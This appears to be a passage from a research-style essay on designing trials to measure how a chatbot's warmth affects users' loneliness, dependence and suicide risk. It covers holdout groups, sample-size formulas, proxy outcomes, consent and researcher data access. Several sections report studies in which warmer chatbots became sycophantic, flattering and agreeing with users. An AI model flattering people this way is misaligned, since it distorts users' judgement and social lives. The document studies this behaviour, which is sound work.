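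If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that warmth is harmful, making the chatbot cooler would cause an average of 6 more deaths a year (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 120), so keeping it warm has the better expected value. A study that settled the question first could prevent up to 12 deaths a year on average, because the company would then make the change only if it helped.

At 20%, the choice is different because making the change immediately would prevent an average of 8 deaths a year. The company should make the change and study it at the same time, unless that would be hard to undo. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) similarly finds that the right standard of evidence for drugs depends on the disease.

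No real study would settle the question completely, but one could still be worth paying for if a plausible result would change the decision. In this example, a company deciding by expected value would change its decision if evidence raised its estimate from 10% to 20%, but not if evidence lowered it to 5%.

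## Measuring the net effect of a personality change

A trial can guide a company's decision only if it could show that the change was a mistake. Staff who have worked on an update will hope it helped, and if they track dozens of measures, a few will improve by chance. The company therefore has to make most of its choices before anyone gets the new version. Suppose it wants to make its default personality cooler. It would take these steps in order:

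1. State the expected benefit and the expected harm as numbers, and publish them.
2. Choose outcomes that could reveal the harm as well as outcomes that could reveal the benefit.
3. Pick a holdout group at random. These users keep the old version while the others get the new one.
4. Follow everyone in both groups, including people who stop using the chatbot.
5. Look separately at vulnerable users, in groups defined before the change.
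6. Fix in advance what result would reverse the change.

A prediction that users will be "healthier" is too vague to be proved wrong. The company could predict that signs of emotional reliance will fall by at least 10% and that loneliness will rise by no more than 0.05 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another). Publishing these predictions in advance makes them harder to revise once the results arrive. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, entered their trial of daily chatbot conversations in a public registry and listed loneliness, well-being and real-life contact as outcomes.

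The second step guards against a repeat of April 2025, when none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. The benefits of a cooler personality will show up mostly in transcripts, for example as fewer declarations of love, but transcripts may miss the harms because those may fall on people who have stopped logging in.

With random assignment, news stories, holidays and other updates reach both groups, so they can't easily explain a difference between them. But the company also has to check that the new version differs in the way it intended. Users called GPT-4o's successors cold, yet *Empathy Is Not What Changed* concluded that they had not lost empathy. A trial comparing those models might have measured the effect of something other than warmth.

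### Leavers, vulnerable users and the rule for reversal

Measuring only the users who stay can make a harmful change look good. Suppose each group has 1,000 users, of whom 900 score 40 on a loneliness scale and 100 score 60, for an average of 42. If the cooler version drives away the 100 loneliest, the remaining users average 40. The company would see a 2-point improvement, although nobody had become less lonely.

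To avoid this, researchers compare everyone they assigned to each version, including those who stopped using it. They need participants' permission at the start to contact them later, and usually have to pay them. Many still don't answer, as Zhang and colleagues found when they contacted their Character.AI users again after a year.

Researchers can measure people while they are away from a product, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI. The trial tested the loss of the whole product, which most participants used mainly for practical tasks, so it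 can't show what losing only a chatbot's warmth would do. A company could still copy the trial's schedule of surveys during and after the break.

Researchers should identify vulnerable users from a survey before the change, because the new personality may affect who mentions distress in the chat. The change may affect these users differently from others. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two versions of a chatbot's reply. The children who preferred the affectionate version had more stress and anxiety, and poorer relationships with family and friends, than the other children. They might gain the most from warmth or be the most likely to rely on it, and an average over all users would hide either effect.

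The company should name only a few such groups. If it tests 20 at the usual 5% threshold and the change affects none of them, there is still about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

A rule for reversal might require the company to restore the old version if loneliness rises by more than 0.05 standard deviations, or if the share of distressed users who contact another person falls by more than 2 percentage points. The rule also has to cover unclear results, for example by extending the trial for three months. If staff check the results at 10 evenly spaced points and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%, so each check needs a stricter threshold. People who don't depend on the product's success should apply the rule. The holdout group also makes reversal easier, because the old version is still running.

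### How many people a trial needs

For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, a common approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the base rate and d is the absolute difference the trial should detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. A difference must be about 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the 5% threshold, and planning for another 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of passing it if the true difference is d. The sum is 2.8, its square is 7.84, and comparing two groups doubles that to about 16.

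For suicide, the annual rate p is 14 per 100,000, or 0.00014. A 20% change is a difference of 0.000028, so n is about 2.9 million people per group. In a year, researchers would expect about 400 deaths in one group and 80 more or fewer in the other.

| Outcome | Base rate | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide within a year | 0.014% | 20% | 2.9 million |
| Suicide within a year | 0.014% | 0.5% | 4.6 billion |
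| A warning sign in a given week | 0.15% | 10% | 1.1 million |

Detecting a 0.5% change in suicides within a year would take two groups of 4.6 billion users, which is more people than there are on Earth. If a company with 800 million users put half of them in each group, it could reliably detect changes of about 1.7% or more after a year, assuming it learned of every death. Detecting a 0.5% change would take it more than 11 years, and it would have replaced both versions by then. In the invented example of 100 million users, a 0.36% rise in other suicides was enough to cancel the 50 lives saved. Comparing deaths could therefore reveal a disaster, but not the small effects that may determine whether a change saves lives overall.

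Hospital-treated self-harm is roughly 10 times as common as suicide in the United States, so a trial measuring it would need about a tenth as many people as one measuring suicide. Detecting a 20% change would be practical, with about 290,000 people per group, but detecting a 0.5% change would still require more than 400 million per group.

Any large company has enough users to detect changes in how often warning signs appear. The holdout can be smaller than the table suggests, because when nearly everyone else gets the new version, most of the uncertainty comes from the holdout. A holdout of about 530,000 people would be enough to detect a 10% change in a sign seen in 0.15% of users.

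For a questionnaire score, the formula for the number of people needed per group becomes 16 divided by the square of the difference, measured in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.05 requires 6,400 people per group. A company needs far fewer people if it can identify vulnerable users beforehand. Suppose a cooler chatbot makes 1% of users lonelier by half a standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average rises by only 0.005, which would take 640,000 people per group to detect. A study of only the affected users would need 64 per group.

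### A month with warmer and cooler models

Between April and June 2025, Kirk and colleagues ran the trial that comes closest to testing a company's choice of chatbot personality. They adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download and modify, to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the least was formal and impersonal. The 297 people who first rated the versions noticed the difference in manner but did not find the replies less coherent.

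They then recruited 2,028 British adults and randomly assigned each to one of five settings: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 is the model's ordinary behavior. Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and varied whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. About 400 people used each setting, and 91% of those who began finished the trial.

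The researchers adjusted the model's activity because users can persuade a chatbot to abandon a written instruction. In a simulation, models that had only been prompted changed their manner by about 4 points on a 10-point scale after requests such as "act more like a tool", while strongly adjusted models hardly changed. A company that tests a new system prompt should therefore expect some users to undo the change.

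The table compares people who used the two warm settings with people who used the two cold ones. The first six rows use 100-point scales. The last two rows combine questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling that it understood them | +10.3 |
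| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 |
| Mood right after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions were more pleasant and created more attachment, but they did not detectably improve health. The confidence interval makes an average effect on emotional health larger than 0.05 standard deviations unlikely in either direction. This is evidence against claims of dramatic effects on the ordinary user, though it can't rule out much smaller effects.

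Attachment and appeal were greatest at the moderately warm setting, 0.5, and lower at the warmest. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about 0.28. If the pattern holds for commercial products, making a typical chatbot slightly warmer would increase attachment, while making it extremely affectionate would put some people off. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

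Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more over the month while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a sign of dependence. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 when people also discussed personal matters. These cases were identified from ratings, not diagnosed, and nobody followed the participants to see whether the pattern led to harm.

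The most important limitation for a company is that the adjustment changed sycophancy along with warmth. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting slightly colder than those in the trial to 89% at one slightly warmer. Participants may therefore have become attached partly because the model agreed with them. They were also paid volunteers who had not chosen this chatbot, and the trial wasn't designed to detect harm to the few people at risk of suicide.

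### Trials in 2026 and shorter experiments

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. They tried to hold tone constant by giving all three versions the same instructions on it. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship.

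At the end, people who used the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. But they spent no less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The researchers think satisfaction fell because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did.

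With about 340 people per group, this trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small effect on well-being. The fall in satisfaction was itself 0.2 standard deviations, and effects that barely reach the detectable size tend to shrink in repeat studies. The researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement could do harm, which probably made the effect larger than it would be in everyday use. They made the neutral version by deleting validating language from its replies, which may also have removed some warmth.

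In this trial, the effects on the main outcomes were no larger among vulnerable users, meaning those with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. That is a reason to protect all users from flattery, not only lonely ones, although the trial was modest in size and its subgroups are too small to settle the question.

Neither trial tested removing only the sycophancy from a warm chatbot, which is the change a cautious company would most like to make. The clearest test would give each of four groups a different combination of high or low warmth and high or low sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues did this with single written replies, and the same design could work equally well over several months.

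Shorter or smaller trials add weaker evidence. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues in which a helpful but unempathetic chatbot slightly reduced loneliness, and a helpful, empathetic and upbeat one reduced it more. Loneliness was measured after a single 15-minute conversation, when warmth is most appealing. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a six-week trial with a more objective outcome, the number of steps people walked. An empathetic coaching chatbot tended to do better, although participants may not have consciously noticed the difference in empathy. The trial was small, and 18 people did not finish.

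Several other experiments varied a chatbot's manner but didn't measure users' welfare. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) randomly assigned people a warm or neutral chatbot and recorded whether their answers matched the chatbot's. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied warmth and competence over 18 brief exchanges and asked about trust. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) tested about 2,400 people in several countries and found that the effects of humanlike design on engagement and trust varied by country. A company with users worldwide should therefore not rely on a trial in one country.

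Volunteers may also respond differently from people who seek out a chatbot for comfort. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that the benefit of talking to an AI depends on having chosen to. If so, trials that assign volunteers to a chatbot will understate how much warmth helps the people who want it. Companies therefore have good reason to run trials among their own users.

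### Choosing proxy outcomes

Deaths are too rare to be the outcome of any practical trial, so a company has to measure other events as proxies. A proxy can mislead when it also reflects something else, as Lu and colleagues' poisoning data show.

**Message classifiers** are the cheapest option, because software can scan conversations in both groups at once. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) used them on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Classifiers are better at showing how the chatbot behaves, such as how often it tells users that it loves them, than at showing how users feel. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the language in 766 people's chat histories could identify those with at least moderate symptoms of depression. The best classifier missed about half of the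 people with such symptoms. Of the people it flagged, 34% had them, compared with 25% of the whole sample.

A poor classifier can still compare two groups if it makes the same mistakes in both, but a new personality may change how people write, and therefore which mistakes the classifier makes. OpenAI warns that its later estimates may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods keep changing. A company should run one fixed version of the classifier on both groups in the same weeks and have clinicians check samples from each.

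**Ratings** mostly measure whether people enjoyed a conversation. Kirk and colleagues' warm models were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, so a one-day test would have greatly overstated their appeal. People can also enjoy conversations that leave them worse off. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked half of a group of French adults to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial included 12,365 people and that those who talked to a chatbot found it pleasant. But they also became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more meals alone. The trial varied use, not personality, so it shows only that pleasant conversations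 don't guarantee a benefit.

A rise or fall in the time people spend with a chatbot can be a good or a bad sign. They may talk to it less because they feel better, because they have found a warmer one or because they have given up on getting help. Time spent with other people is more informative, though the company has to ask users about it.

**Well-being questionnaires** come closest to measuring how users are doing, and researchers can also give them to people who have stopped using the chatbot. But the most distressed users may not reply. If more people in one group fail to reply, the comparison can mislead, just as it can when researchers count only the users who stay.

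How many people follow a chatbot's referrals matters more than how many referrals it makes, because it could mention a hotline in every reply without helping anyone. To count the people who follow the advice, a company could give each version of the chatbot its own link to a hotline's website and survey a sample of users a week later. It would need both methods, because clicks miss people who phone directly or talk to a friend, and surveys depend on memory.

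### How silence can look like improvement

The most misleading result would be a fall in recorded distress because people had stopped confiding in the chatbot. Suppose two groups of 1 million users each start with 3,000 people who are seriously distressed. With the warm version, half of them mention it, so the classifier records 1,500 people, or 0.15%. With the cooler version, distress rises by 5% to 3,150 people, but only 43% mention it, so the classifier records about 1,350.

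The company would see a 10% improvement, roughly what a trial with 1.1 million people per group could detect, even though 150 more people were distressed. Conversely, a warmer version could raise recorded distress simply because more people felt able to talk.

People may confide less in a colder chatbot. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial were slightly more comfortable sharing personal information with the warm models. Sometimes a chat is the only record of a person's distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If someone like her finds a new version too cold to confide in, the company's data will show one fewer person at risk, even though she may still be suicidal.

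Surveying random samples from both groups outside the chat would expose the problem. If both groups report equal distress in the survey but the classifier detects less in one, people in that group are probably telling the chatbot less. The company could also ask users whether they had held something back and whether they had told anyone else. Users who stop confiding in the chatbot may be better off if they confide in a friend instead, but probably not if they now tell nobody.

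### When a company can't randomize

A company may have to change its chatbot for everyone at once, or may not think about measurement until later. In either case, three designs work better than comparing the same users before and after the change. That comparison is an interrupted time series, which has the weaknesses that prolonged the antidepressant dispute.

A **staggered release** introduces the change to some countries or groups of users before others. Suppose the average loneliness score rises from 40 to 43 where the new version arrives first, and from 41 to 42 where it hasn't arrived yet. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 3 − 1 = 2 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would otherwise have changed by the same amount. An exam season or a heat wave in one country could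 break that assumption.

People in the waiting countries may also read that their chatbot is about to become less warm, and some will react before the change. Once the last group has the new version, no comparison group remains, so the design can miss effects that are slow to appear. Randomizing the release order removes the worry that the company chose the easiest countries first.

**Comparison with unaffected users** might match people who lost GPT-4o with people who had always used another model. But GPT-4o's last users were paying subscribers who selected it for every chat, so they differed from almost everyone else. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which tracked the Reddit posts of AI companion users and several control groups, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Companion users began posting about 50% more often relative to one group, but showed no significant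 change relative to another. Researchers should use more than one comparison group and be suspicious when the results disagree.

**Linked health records** could capture hospital visits and deaths that a company never hears about. Lagerberg and colleagues used such records to study antidepressants in Stockholm. To study chatbots this way, a health registry would have to match user accounts to patients, which many people would refuse. If 5% agreed, a company would have to ask about 57 million people per group to get the 2.9 million needed to detect a 20% change in suicide. Those who agreed might also be healthier or more trusting than the rest. Records can also miss people who never seek care, so a chatbot that discouraged people from getting help could seem to reduce illness, much as diagnoses of depression fell after the FDA's warnings.

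Linkage works best when added to random assignment. It lets researchers follow the people in a trial for years after the surveys stop, but it can't make two different groups of users comparable.

### Consent, privacy and withheld safeguards

A company that sets out to study people's mental health is doing more than releasing a product, and users have a reasonable claim to know that they are part of the study. This is a reason to require consent for a trial that gives half of users a new personality, even though the company can give it to everyone without asking and the trial exposes fewer people to a possible mistake.

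Telling participants which version they have can bias the result, since those told they have the "colder" version may feel worse because of the label. Ibrahim and colleagues obtained consent but didn't tell participants which version they had. Kirk and colleagues had approval from an ethics committee, gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm, and afterwards explained the study's aims and offered guidance on relationships with AI. A company could recruit a research panel of users who agree in advance to small style changes and surveys, with an explanation afterwards. The panel would leave out people who decline, so the company should also compare simple totals, such as hotline clicks, across all users.

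Whether a holdout group is fair depends on what the company withholds from it. The company can correct dangerous replies for everyone at once and randomize only the tone of ordinary conversation, where it doesn't know which version is better. The benefit of some safeguards is also uncertain. Switching distressed users to another model might protect them or might teach them to say less, and a trial is defensible until the company knows which. An independent group should monitor the results and be able to end the trial early.

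Children need stricter rules. A parent's consent isn't enough if the child doesn't want to take part. From January 2027, New York's law will also prohibit some of the warm versions that researchers might want to test on minors.

Measuring welfare also creates sensitive data. A file linking chats about suicide to hospital records could do great damage if it leaked or a court demanded it. The company can avoid much of this risk by sending a health registry only a list of users and the version each one had, without transcripts, and having the registry return only the number of deaths or hospital visits in each group. Sehgal and colleagues likewise recommend against using chat histories to screen individuals for depression.

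### What outside researchers would need

People outside the companies can already learn a little from public sources. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that Reddit posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o and long before OpenAI publicly committed to acting on mental health. Tracking posts this way could give early warning, but it can't show how people who never post were doing. Sehgal and colleagues instead asked survey participants to donate their chat histories. They obtained 187,093 conversations, but from far too few people to study rare harms.

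Companies share some figures of their own. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) draws on aggregated data about how often people use ChatGPT and for what. Usage totals can't reveal whether a personality change helped or hurt anyone. To find that out, independent researchers would need:

- the date and content of every change to a chatbot's personality, including small edits to the system prompt, so that they don't credit one change with another's effects;
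- records of which users got which version, with names removed, and a way to invite users from both groups to answer surveys, even after they leave;
- the rates of warning signs in each group, not just percentage reductions;
- the classifiers themselves, or at least their error rates for each version;
- continued access to withdrawn models, so that others can repeat a trial;
- the right to publish the results without the company's approval.

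Giving researchers all of this would cost money and expose the company to lawsuits if a trial found harm. An independent body could reduce the privacy risk by holding the data and running approved analyses itself. The right to publish would be the hardest to secure, but without it the public would be most likely to hear about trials that favored the company's decision.
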